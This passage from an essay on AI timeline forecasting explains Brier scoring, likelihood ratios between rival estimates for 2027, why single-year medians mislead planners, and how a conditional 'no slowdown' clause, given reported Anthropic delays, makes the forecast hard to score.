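The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their 100 forecasts a probability of 92.5% and 45% came true, their score was 0.47. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

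The outcome on one date can't settle who is the better forecaster. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI arriving by July 2027 at 6%, and he attributed an estimate of 50% to Anthropic. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence would favor his estimate by less than two to one. If it has, the evidence would favor the 50% estimate by about eight to one. Earlier milestones provide more tests if people agree in advance how to measure them.

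Naming a single year also forces people to plan, but it can lead them to plan badly. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for some development, and its advisers see a 25% chance of it within two years and a 50% chance within five. If they report only the median, five years, the government may think it can wait three years before starting. The full forecast shows that even if the government starts now, there is a 25% chance that it won't be ready in time.

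The most likely year can be even more misleading than the median. Kahn and Wiener noted that the most likely of a thousand possible futures may still have a probability of less than 1%. Readers who took "AI 2027" as a prediction of the year mistook the most likely year in a wide distribution for the whole forecast. A table of probabilities by year avoids this, and people can score it every December.

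The new forecast for 2027 has another gap, because it applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", and a modest one may have begun. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work. Amodei (2026) also proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters could say either that they were wrong or that their condition wasn't met. To avoid this ambiguity, they would have to specify in advance how long a delay, and at how many companies, would count as substantial.
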